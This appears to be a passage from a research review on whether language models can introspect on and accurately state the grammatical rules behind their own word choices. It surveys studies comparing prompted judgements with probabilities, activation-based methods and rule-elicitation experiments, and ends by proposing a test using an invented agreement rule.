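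Some of the disagreement comes from how the two sides score answers. A chat program normally draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so its answers can vary even when the probabilities stay fixed. If "yes" always had a probability of 93%, two successive answers would differ 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT-4's did. A bias towards "yes" also matters much more when the model judges one sentence at a time. The model might accept both versions of a sentence while giving "yes" a higher probability for the grammatical one. It would then fail the ungrammatical item in Dentella and colleagues' test but pass a comparison of the two. Researchers still had to compare judgements and probabilities within the same models to test whether both come from the same knowledge.

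### Two scores for one preference

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison in 21 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral), with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers needed open models because most companies don't release their commercial models' probabilities.

They used 1,048 minimal pairs. Ten came from each of the 67 types of contrast in BLiMP, a standard English test set, and the other 378 came from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that differed by a single word. For each pair, they computed the model's preference for sentence *S*₁ over sentence *S*₂ in two ways. The direct score is the usual difference in string probability:

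ΔDirect = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

For the prompted score, they asked the model to answer "1" or "2" and read off the probability of each answer. Models often favour one position in a list, so they asked twice, with *S*₁ first in prompt *p*₁ and second in prompt *p*₂, and averaged the results:

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | *p*₁) − log P("2" | *p*₁)) + (log P("2" | *p*₂) − log P("1" | *p*₂))]

Suppose the model prefers "1" by 1.5 when the "are" sentence comes first and by 0.5 when that sentence comes second. The prompted score is then (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which is a mild preference for "are", even though the model chose the first option both times.

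They tried eight wordings of the prompt. Five presented both sentences and asked, for example, which was more acceptable. The other three asked about each sentence separately, and the researchers subtracted one result from the other. Some wordings asked what the model itself would write, including one that addressed it as a large language model. The distinction is useful because a good judge of grammar should sometimes disagree with the probabilities. BERT, for instance, often gave the wrong form of a verb a higher probability because that form was much more common. A model that judged such a sentence correctly would contradict its own probabilities. But the answer to a question about what the model would write should match them, so correct grammatical judgement wouldn't explain a mismatch there.

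### How well the judgements match the probabilities

All the models scored above chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted. Song and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models understand the prompts better. This fits Hu and Levy's argument that a small model's wrong answers can reflect difficulty with the task, but the larger models' results also mean that probabilities are not always the more accurate measure.

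Two accurate methods will often give the same answer simply because both are right. The researchers therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only about 0.25 across the models and prompts. Suppose both methods are right on 85% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 raises this to about 81%. The methods would then share only about a third of their errors, so a list of the pairs the model misjudged would omit most of the pairs on which its probabilities were wrong. Judgements with this level of agreement would be a poor basis for extracting a rule like Rule B, which was meant to predict the model's mistakes.

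The sizes of the preferences didn't match well either. The researchers kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since models differ little on easy pairs. Even when both scores came from the same model, their correlation never exceeded 0.25, a level at which one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Choosing difficult pairs probably lowered this figure, because correlations among the OLMo models averaged about 0.36 on the full set. But judgements would be most useful on difficult pairs, because the textbook rule already predicts the model's behaviour on easy ones.

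### Asking about the next word

Judging grammar might be an unusually demanding form of self-report, so Song and colleagues also tried a task closer to what a language model normally does. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and two possible last words, such as "marriage" and "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing to a woman. The direct score compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. For the prompted score, they asked the model which word was the better continuation or which it was more likely to produce.

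The researchers used four sets of 1,000 items. The first came from Wikipedia, and the second came from news articles published after most of the models' training data had been collected. For the third, the researchers replaced the words in news sentences with random words of the same part of speech. The fourth consisted of random sequences of words. The last two sets have no right answers, so the two scores can't agree on them merely because both are correct.

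Both methods were nearly perfect on the Wikipedia and news items. On the two artificial sets, the models showed almost no preference for the original word when prompted. The prompted scores were still somewhat related to the probabilities, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. The prompts in this task directly concern the probabilities the model computes, so the difficulty of grammar can't fully explain the poor match in the first experiment.

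### Why the comparison needs a near twin

A positive correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities doesn't prove that the model has access to those probabilities. Two models trained on similar English text will tend to give similar answers and probabilities, so the first model's answers will partly predict the second's probabilities even though it has no access to them. The first model's answers will usually predict its own probabilities better still, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. To establish privileged self-access, researchers must show that a model's answers fit its own probabilities better than this similarity can explain.

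The OLMo models allow an especially close comparison. Song and colleagues had several versions at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and versions of the same size were trained on the same data in different orders. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another version of the same size. The table gives the average correlation between one OLMo model's answers and another's probabilities, and how much the correlation changes when both come from the same model.

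| Test items | Different OLMo models | Change for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, difficult pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. However, twins can be too similar for this test to work. Suppose that a model's answers resemble a twin's probabilities only because they reflect its own. Then:

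correlation with the twin = (correlation with itself) × (correlation between the twins' probabilities)

If a model's judgements correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its twin's, then its judgements correlate at 0.19 with the twin's probabilities. Real self-access would then produce a difference of only 0.01, about the size of the changes in the table. Song and colleagues report that the twins' direct scores were not significantly less similar to each other than a model's scores are to themselves, so this problem may well affect their test.

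The less similar models provide better evidence, because self-access should make a visible difference when models differ. On the difficult grammar pairs, a model's answers fitted the probabilities of unrelated models only 0.03 less well than its own. If models had self-access, their answers should still fit their own probabilities best after adjusting for how similar the models' probabilities were. Instead, after the researchers made this adjustment, the fit was about 0.05 better for unrelated models, and for other members of the same family, than for the model itself. The answers therefore seem to carry information that many models share, such as which sentences are grammatical in English, and little about the model giving them.

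The evidence is weaker for the largest models. Among those with at least 70 billion parameters, the adjusted differences on the same pairs were about 0.02 in the direction self-access predicts, but were not statistically significant. There are far fewer models of this size to compare, and none has a near twin. Song and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find an effect doesn't prove its absence, and that larger, closed models might show one. That caveat is more important now because their 21 models date from 2024.

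### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking inward*, Felix Binder and others (2025) fine-tuned models to predict facts about their own behaviour, such as the second character of their output if they received a certain prompt. According to Song and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. Binder and his co-authors concluded that models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

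The two studies can both be right, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and a model might be able to learn to report its own choices even if it doesn't do so spontaneously. But Binder and his co-authors did not control for how similar the models were. A model may learn to predict itself more easily because its behaviour before training already resembles what it has to predict, and a nearly identical model would have nearly the same advantage. One could settle this by training two nearly identical models to predict the verb choices of one of them, then testing both on new sentences where their own choices differ. Self-access would give the model that made the choices an advantage on those sentences, but resemblance alone would not.

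A model trained to predict its own verbs could help researchers extract rules even without self-access, provided its predictions were accurate. They would still have to check whether the extra training had changed the verb choices they wanted to explain.

### Judgements as a test of comprehension

A model's grammaticality judgements may be evidence about its grammar even if they don't measure what it would write. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, argues for using both judgements and probabilities. He tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He used 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

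String probability beat chance in every model and did better than prompting in the small ones. In some larger models, asking which sentence was better gave much higher accuracy, up to 95.3% in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Asking for a yes or no about each sentence separately worked less well, which suggests that the format of Dentella and colleagues' questions may have contributed to their models' poor results.

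Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphasised words unless the context calls for them. Both sentences in a pair are then improbable regardless of where the emphasis belongs, which makes comparing their probabilities less reliable. In a prompt, the model reads the emphasis as part of the text it is given. To test this explanation, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which models should be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for string probability than for the choice between two sentences, and the number of cases in which a choice prompt significantly beat probability rose from five to twelve.

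The same might happen with agreement in nonsense sentences, which Pasternak suggests testing. Both verb forms were improbable in Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, so comparing their probabilities may have understated what the network had learned. "The keys to the cabinet are" is ordinary English, so this is not a reason to prefer prompts for sentences like it.

Pasternak likens string probability to production and prompting to comprehension. A model could use different knowledge for each, and neither would be the true measure of its grammar. This is plausible for agreement, because a model has to predict "are" at "cabinet", before it reads the verb, but can judge the sentence afterwards. Li and Kim's probes, for example, found a grammaticality signal at the verb but not before it. But Pasternak's experiments compare only accuracy, so they don't show that a model has two separate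 bodies of knowledge. The two methods could differ in accuracy because they draw on the same knowledge in different ways. Pasternak also notes that Song and colleagues' case against introspection rests on null results.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

All these studies infer self-access from a model's answers. Researchers at Anthropic looked for it in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens to find internal states that a model is disposed to put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final activations, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This average is a table of numbers *J*. For new activations *h*, the lens gives a score to every token in the vocabulary:

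scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here norm adjusts the scale of the final activations, *W* converts them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens on the list are those that *h* makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Each token has its own direction in activation space. J-space is the researchers' term for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. These states account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

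Interventions suggest this small part largely determines what a model can report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of such concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, even though it held about 93% of the variation.

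In the examples tested, grammatical properties entered the J-space only when the model was asked about them. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the task was to supply that word, the model correctly chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the task was to name the word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three places in the same passage. The results for the past tense were similar. Since the model's next words were appropriate, it must have used the grammatical property even when the property's name did not appear in the lens.

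In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after the model had read a passage in Spanish. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, lists correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also found that features outside the J-space mostly related to low-level syntax and bookkeeping. If number agreement works in the same way, a model could match "are" to "keys" without representing the word "plural" in a form it can report.

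Another of Gurnee and colleagues' results counts against the idea that Song and colleagues found a poor match because probabilities come from outside the J-space and judgements from inside it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each word, over a range of layers, while sparing words that the model was about to produce. Accuracy on questions that required several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, but accuracy on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are acceptable, hardly changed. The model could therefore still sort good sentences from bad ones without most of the states that it uses for reports. It may need no more access to the reason to judge that "The keys to the cabinet is" is wrong than it needs to write "are".

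The lens finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and a grammatical distinction may not correspond neatly to one. The experiments used Claude models, so the results may not carry over to the older open models that Song and colleagues tested. Even when "adjective" appears in the lens, the name may not come from the state that selects the next word, because the model could work out the part of speech from the passage a second time. Researchers could test this for agreement by altering the direction that encodes number after "The keys to the cabinet" and asking the model whether the subject is plural. If the verb changed but the answer didn't, the report would have a different source from the choice of verb.

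## Asking the model to state the rule

A model can judge "The keys to the cabinet is" to be wrong without stating a rule. The most direct way to extract the rule is to ask for it, but for English agreement a model could repeat the answer from a grammar book. Researchers can make this harder in several ways. They can ask about new sentences, whose analysis nobody has published even though the grammar is in textbooks. They can invent a language and show examples of it in the prompt. Or they can train a pattern into the model's parameters and then ask about it with no examples in the prompt. This last method is the closest to how a model learns English agreement.

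### New sentences from a well-described language

In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) gave language models the kind of problem that linguistics students get. The paper's 2025 version covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model received 30 new items for each of four tasks. Three linguistics graduate students marked every answer right or wrong, and the majority mark counted.

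One task used ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The model had to say whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a tree (a diagram of how the words group into phrases) for each reading. A second task covered recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same type. A third covered movement. Many linguists hold that "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" starts at the end of the sentence and moves to the front, and the tree has to mark where it started.

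| Trees drawn correctly | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 33% or less | 63% |
| Recursion | about 36% | 87% |
| Movement | 20%, 20% and 27% | 93% |

The models scored far higher when asked only whether a sentence was ambiguous or recursive, but those scores mean little. Every test sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On recursion, the three older models scored 100%, and o1 lost marks for answering no three times. The trees are much better evidence, because a model can't produce a correct tree just by answering yes.

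The recursion task comes close to testing the hardest part of the agreement rule, which is finding the subject. One item was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". Beguš and colleagues report that o1 worked out how the clauses were nested, then added another layer: "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". The new sentence is nearly unreadable but grammatical, and each of its four verbs has a different subject. Such sentences hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so o1 probably didn't copy the structure.

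It is unclear whether o1 uses that analysis when it chooses a verb. Beguš and colleagues hope that prompts like theirs can show whether a model's correct behaviour draws on sentence structure or only on which words tend to occur together. They also point out that the training text must have contained worked examples, or the models wouldn't know the notation. A correct tree for a new sentence therefore shows that a model can apply a published method rather than just repeat examples, but it doesn't show what the model does when nobody asks for a tree.

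The researchers suggest that o1 did better because it writes out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before it answers. If they are right, o1 may have worked out much of its analysis in that text. A model assigns a probability to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" without writing anything first, so stating a rule and predicting a word could involve quite different computations.

The standard for success has also changed. In *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion*, Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) describe GPT-4 as the first large model to show metalinguistic abilities, which means it can analyse language as well as use it. In the 2025 results, most of GPT-4's trees were wrong, and Beguš and colleagues now suggest that o1 may be the first. All four models are now old, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about what models can do today.

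### Accents in an Ancient Greek exercise

Filan's Ancient Greek challenge is useful here because Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers even though the rules are in print and it seems to have known them. Filan set the challenge in his original April post, *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Filan, 2026), using an exercise from the third chapter of a beginner's textbook. He had studied Greek for a week and could already see the mistakes, which the model corrected when he gave it fairly specific hints. Entrants could give the model every Greek textbook or have it teach them the language, but they could not tell it the answer.

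Besides the change from acute to grave, the exercise depended on the accent rule for ἐστιν ("is") and εἰσιν ("are"). *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* explains that the word before them gets an acute accent on its last vowel if it has room for one, so νῆσος ("island") becomes νῆσός ἐστιν. If it has no room, the accent goes on the verb instead, as in λόγος ἐστίν ("it is a word"). Several of the answers that readers posted had γράμματα εἰσιν ("are letters") instead of γράμματά εἰσιν, even though the next sentence of the exercise printed the correct form.

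Filan found that Opus 4.6 almost never treated accents as something to check. This would explain why having the model review its work or choose the best of many attempts didn't help. He had the impression that such strategies did worse on average than the exercise alone with extended reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 on a system of several agents and also got a wrong answer. Filan guesses that the exercise led the model to write like an English speaker learning Greek, for whom accents are difficult, but he doesn't know how to test this.

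One objection is that the model may have taken the exercise literally and put in the words exactly as listed. Filan replies that other exercises in the book require changes to the words, and that Opus 4.6 did change some accents, such as consistently changing ἀλλά ("but") to ἀλλὰ. He suggests it made this change because ἀλλά always leads into another word, so the model has nearly always seen it with the grave accent. If so, the model may have remembered the usual form of one very common word, much as BERT favoured the more common form of a verb, and the change would be poor evidence that it was trying to apply the rule.

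The better evidence that Opus 4.6 knew the rules is that it translated the same passage into Greek without errors. It therefore seems to have failed to notice that the rules applied to the exercise. Nobody appears to have used the model's own statement of the rules to solve the exercise. Filan thinks that asking the model what was relevant to the exercise might not have brought up accents, but that asking what the first five chapters of a textbook cover might have. If so, Opus 4.6 could have stated the rule even though it broke it in the exercise.

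Opus 4.7 solved the exercise with extended reasoning but had failed when Filan first tried it without. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro also succeeded with extended reasoning. Filan offers two guesses about Opus 4.7, that it splits Greek text into tokens more conveniently and that it is more capable. A reader commenting on *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* compared the two models' tokens and found that they split the Greek words in the same way, differing only in how they handled the underscores that mark a blank. This counts against the guess about tokens. Written reasoning probably let Opus 4.7 bring up accents before it answered, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 failed with extended reasoning too.

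### Sound rules in invented languages

A published grammar is no help with a language that somebody has just invented. For their fourth task, Beguš and colleagues made up 30 small languages of 40 words each. Every language followed one rule about its sounds, and the model had to state the rule in the notation

A → B / C _ D

which means that sound A turns into B when it stands between C and D.

In one of the languages, fricatives (sounds such as "f", "s" and "z") double between vowels. The list included "affo", "amessi" and "pozzija", but also "hao", where the "h" stays single because it starts the word. o1 stated the rule correctly. GPT-4 identified the doubling of fricatives but wrote that it happened before unstressed vowels, although the list didn't mark stress. Llama wrote that consonants double before any vowel, which "hao" disproves. GPT-3.5 gave seven unrelated rules.

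All the models except GPT-3.5 identified about 68% of the sounds that changed and about 68% of what they changed into. This part was easier because the prompt already listed the sounds to look at. o1 identified the environment, the C and D of the formula, correctly in 19 of 30 languages (63%), while the other models stayed below 14%. Some of the rules, including this one about fricatives, are rare in real languages and in the linguistics literature, so o1 is very unlikely to have got its score by reciting memorized rules.

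This is good evidence that a model can work out a rule from examples and put it into words. But the rule describes 40 words in the prompt, and a linguist could write such a rule for a language they don't speak. The task didn't include producing new words in the invented languages, so the 63% measures the rules' correctness but not their fidelity to the model's own behaviour.

### Stated rules and the answers that came before them

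In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated three psychology experiments, originally run with people, on two OpenAI models: GPT-4o and o3-mini, the latter trained to reason before answering. After each test, they asked the model what patterns it had noticed.

One experiment resembles the wug test, but the plural rule has exceptions. The model read short paragraphs with nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns formed the plural with -ka ("mawg", "mawgka"), and the other four each had their own ending, such as -po or -lee. In the other version, three nouns were regular and six were exceptions. The model then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. The table gives the share of those plurals that ended in -ka.

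| Learner | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Plurals in -ka in the examples | 75.5% | 59.2% |

The adults and o3-mini used -ka about as often as it occurred in the examples. The children came closer to behaving as if they had a rule when most nouns were regular and no rule when most were exceptions. GPT-4o's use of -ka also changed with the number of exceptions, but in both versions it used -ka much less than the children did.

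Ma and Xu then asked each model how it had chosen the endings. o3-mini correctly named -ka as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs with five regular nouns, and in 7 of 15 with three. GPT-4o reported a regular pattern in 6 and 2 runs respectively, but never correctly identified the ending. In some runs it counted both -ka and -po as regular. Yet with five regular nouns it had put -ka on 41.7% of the new nouns. This doesn't necessarily mean it had learned a rule it couldn't state, because -ka was also the ending it had read most often.

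There is some evidence that o3-mini's stated rule was related to its behaviour. In the version with three regular nouns, runs that named -ka also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.66. The comparison has to be made run by run because some runs of o3-mini put -ka on every noun and others on none. "Add -ka" would have a fidelity of 100% in the first kind of run and 0% in the second, so the average over all runs does not describe either kind.

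Another of the experiments is closer to agreement, because one word has to match another. Sentences had the form "alt deech erd hift". The marker "alt" could go only with one set of words (such as "deech"), and "erd" only with another (such as "hift"), though the two pairs could come in either order. The model read 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 others, half of them wrong. Some of the wrong ones had words in the wrong order or used a word of the wrong type. Others had the right pattern but paired markers with words from the wrong set, as in "alt hift erd deech".

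People quickly learned the order but had trouble with the partners. The models behaved differently, accepting no wrong sentences but rejecting many correct ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence.

When asked to explain its judgments, o3-mini often replied that it had no general rule and had called a sentence correct only if it matched one of the examples. This reply is useless as a description of the language, but it describes o3-mini's behavior well. It predicts that the model will reject correct sentences it hasn't seen, which it did repeatedly. No grammar book contains such a rule, so reciting a rule from a grammar book cannot explain the reply.

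GPT-4o's explanations sounded more like grammar. In every run it distinguished the markers from the other words, and it usually got part of the word order right, but it never correctly stated which marker went with which words. Ma and Xu's figures suggest that it did not judge sentences by the rule it stated, although they see the two as matching. If it had, it should have accepted sentences like "alt hift erd deech" about as often as correct ones, or about 60% of the time, but it rejected them all. Its judgements must therefore have depended on something its explanations left out, whether that was knowledge of which words went together or resemblance to the 24 examples.

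The third experiment used strings of letters from two small automata. Ma and Xu paired each correct string, such as "X X V J", with one that had a single wrong letter, and told the models after each judgement whether they were right. Both models improved with practice, as people do, and both answered questions about the simpler automaton better than those about the harder one. Ma and Xu marked these answers against the true automaton rather than the model's own judgements, so the experiment provides little evidence about fidelity.

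In all of these comparisons, the model may have reread its earlier answers and described what it found, as any other reader could. The prompt for the plural experiment opens the questions with "Let's reflect on this game", which suggests that those answers were still in the conversation. If they were, o3-mini's account of its own mistakes is much less remarkable. Asking again in a new conversation wouldn't solve the problem, because that would also remove the invented language.

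### Stating a good rule and failing to apply it

In Ma and Xu's study, GPT-4o judged sentences better than its stated rule would have. GPT-4 had earlier shown the opposite problem. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had it propose rules for several kinds of puzzles. One used a small invented language in which commands made of nonsense words translate into colour words, so that "dax" means RED. GPT-4 wrote a set of grammar rules from 14 examples. A separate parsing program then applied the rules to the examples, and GPT-4 could revise the rules after seeing where they went wrong.

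| Method | Single answers right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers without stating rules | 61.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4's first rules, applied by the parser | 77.0% | 46% |
| Best of five sets of rules, up to three rounds | 93.3% | 85% |

A task counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. When GPT-4 applied its own rules instead of having the parser apply them, the share of correct tasks fell from over 80% to almost zero. Qiu and colleagues call this puzzling, since people who have worked out a rule can normally use it.

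The table also puts a limit on fidelity, although Qiu and colleagues didn't measure it. Where one method is right more often than another, the two must give different answers at least as often as the difference between their scores:

fidelity of the first rules ≤ 100% − (77.0% − 61.7%) = 84.7%

fidelity of the revised rules ≤ 100% − (93.3% − 61.7%) = 68.4%

So the revision made the rules describe the language better, but it lowered the maximum share of GPT-4's unaided answers that they could match. This is not a flaw in the method, which was meant to solve puzzles. However, someone who read the final rules as an account of what GPT-4 had been doing would have been wrong about nearly a third of its answers, at minimum.

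GPT-4 did worse when the output words were also nonsense, although the rules were the same. In a different set of puzzles, a single wrong example out of eight lowered its accuracy considerably. When its rule failed on a case, it tended to add an exception for that case and keep the rest of the rule. For example, it changed "Remove the value 2" into a rule that removes 6 if there is one and otherwise removes 2. Such a rule looks like Rule B, the textbook rule with an added exception for the model's mistakes. But GPT-4 adds these exceptions to fit the examples, and they may have nothing to do with the model's habits.

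GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer work suggests that models can sometimes follow a strange rule when it is described in words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama without giving any examples. They chose rules for which the usual patterns of English would often lead to the wrong output. Each model produced 50 texts per rule, from three wordings of the prompt. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. On translation tasks, some outputs matched the answer key exactly.

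This experiment tests whether a stated rule changes behaviour, which is the reverse of extraction. It is still relevant because if a model could never act on a stated rule, its statements and behaviour would probably not share a source. The results make that extreme case unlikely. They don't show that the gap Qiu and colleagues found has closed, because the tasks are different and Zimmerman and colleagues mainly looked for a shift in the direction the rule predicts, which is a lower standard than getting a whole task right. The paper also covers only some of the project's 14 rules.

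### Patterns learned in training and then put into words

When the examples are in the prompt, the model can refer to them while it writes its explanation. It can't refer to its training data that way, so a model that describes a pattern from its training must have stored something about the pattern. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested for this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (training the finished models further on new material). Each training item gave a small piece of evidence about a hidden fact, but none stated it.

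| Task | Example of the training | Question afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? | France |
| Coins | One flip of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time | How likely is heads? | 0.7 |
| Functions | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? | *x* divided by 3, rounded down |
| Mixture of functions | −9 gives −10, or −27 | Which functions could be at work? | *x* − 1 and 3*x* |
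| Parity | Whether X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? | 0 |

For the Functions task, the training covered 19 functions with random names such as "rkadzu". The model saw only inputs and outputs, about 5,000 relevant ones for any given question, and never a definition or a question that asked for one. The exceptions were questions about adding and combining functions, which were part of the training. The researchers then asked in plain English what a function computed, with no examples in the prompt.

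A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training. To estimate how often it would do so by chance, the researchers asked about the other functions and counted how often the model gave that definition. If the model always gives one of the 19 definitions, this baseline is 1/19, or about 5%. GPT-3.5 scored above its baselines in all five tasks. GPT-4, which the researchers did not train on functions because of the cost, did better than GPT-3.5 on the other four.

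The ability was unreliable, however. GPT-3.5 completely failed to learn some functions, and Treutlein and colleagues describe the results as weakest for smaller models and complicated structures, which would include an agreement rule with several exceptions.

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same training items in the prompt, without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned model in every task and basically failed at locations, coins and parity. If the fine-tuned model were recalling stored examples and working out the pattern when asked, having the examples in the prompt should have made the task easier. It more probably worked out the hidden fact during training. The comparison isn't entirely fair to prompting, since fine-tuning used far more examples, but going from 10 examples to 200 in the prompt made little difference.

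In these tasks, as with the sound rules, a statement can be correct without describing the model. The fine-tuned models could often identify City 50337 as Paris. They predicted its distance from faraway cities quite well, with an average error of 283 km, but did much worse for cities less than 2,000 km away because the training contained no such short distances. So "City 50337 is Paris" is correct but a bad guide to the model's answers about nearby cities. Treutlein and colleagues scored the statements against the truth, as most studies do, so their results don't include a figure for fidelity.

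Betley and colleagues (2025) went further and asked models about their own behaviour. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), they found that models fine-tuned only on examples of a behaviour can infer it and give a fitting description of it when asked. This is very close to what rule extraction needs. A model that can report a newly acquired habit, without having read that it has the habit, is doing more than repeating its training text.

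But the model may be doing something simpler than examining itself. Before fine-tuning, these models were trained on a huge amount of text in which behaviour appears alongside its description, such as code with comments or lists of values with the formulas that produced them. So the model had probably linked the computation "divide by 3 and round down" to the words for it before it was fine-tuned on "rkadzu". Fine-tuning then only has to attach a new name to a computation the model can already do and describe. *Out-of-Context Abduction* lends this some support, because its main claim is that models use facts stated in earlier training text to make inferences about examples of behaviour.

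The Mixture of functions task addresses only part of the objection. It gives the model no name to attach to anything, and GPT-3.5 still did better than its baseline, but *x* − 1 and 3*x* are very familiar functions. The objection is more serious for grammar. "The verb agrees with its subject" is a stock phrase, and a model that has learned a new pair of verb forms could use it because it roughly fits, without any access to what the model learned. To rule this out, the test has to use a pattern that no stock phrase describes.

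### A test with an invented agreement rule

Testing whether a model can state the rule behind its own verb choices requires an unpublished rule with exceptions too odd to guess. Suppose English had two extra verbs, "dap" and "tiv", as in "The keys to the cabinet dap on the table". "Dap" goes with plural subjects and "tiv" with singular ones, except in two cases. Animal subjects always take "tiv", and if "near" follows the subject, the verb matches the noun after "near".

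| Opening | Verb | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | dap | plural subject |
| The key to the cabinets | tiv | singular subject |
| The dogs in the garden | tiv | animal |
| The keys near the cabinet | tiv | "cabinet" is singular |
| The dogs near the cabinets | none | the exceptions conflict |

The test would then go as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on thousands of such sentences, none of which mentions a rule. Keep the exceptions rare, so that the model learns them imperfectly, and leave out all sentences in which they conflict.
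2. Give the model new openings and record whether "dap" or "tiv" has the higher probability after each.
3. In a new conversation, with no examples, ask when it writes "dap" and when it writes "tiv". Repeat this many times, with and without written reasoning.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the model's choices apply each stated rule to the same openings. The model shouldn't do this itself, given how badly GPT-4 applied its own rules.
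5. Compare the results with the invented rule, which gives correctness, and with the model's choices, which gives fidelity.

We can decide this by looking at the model's errors. Suppose the model departs from the invented rule on 30 of 200 openings, in most cases because it has extended the exception for "near" to "beside" and "behind". Here are two rules it might state.

| Stated rule (invented figures) | Correctness | Fidelity | Errors predicted |
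|---|---|---|---|
| The invented rule, perfectly stated | 200 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 0 of 30 |
| The same, but with "near, beside or behind" | 172 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 24 of 30 |

The first would be impressive, since the model would have worked out an unpublished rule from examples. But it would describe the training data and miss all of the model's own mistakes. Only the second would describe the model. The two are hard to distinguish by a high fidelity score alone (85% against 95% here), so the study should report the errors separately.

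Openings such as "The dogs near the cabinets" make the test stricter still. The invented rule doesn't determine which verb should follow them, so the model can't choose correctly by applying the rule. It will still favor one verb, perhaps quite consistently. If the model states that the exception for animals takes priority, and its choices match, the statement contains information about the model that isn't in the training data.

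Three comparisons would help to interpret a success. The first is the baseline that Treutlein and colleagues used, which estimates how well a lucky guess can do from the statements of models trained on other invented rules. The second is with a near twin, trained on the same sentences in a different order, to test for privileged self-access. The third would give the model's recorded choices to an unrelated model and ask it to write the rule. If the unrelated model did just as well, asking the original model about itself would save some work but reveal nothing that an outside observer couldn't find.

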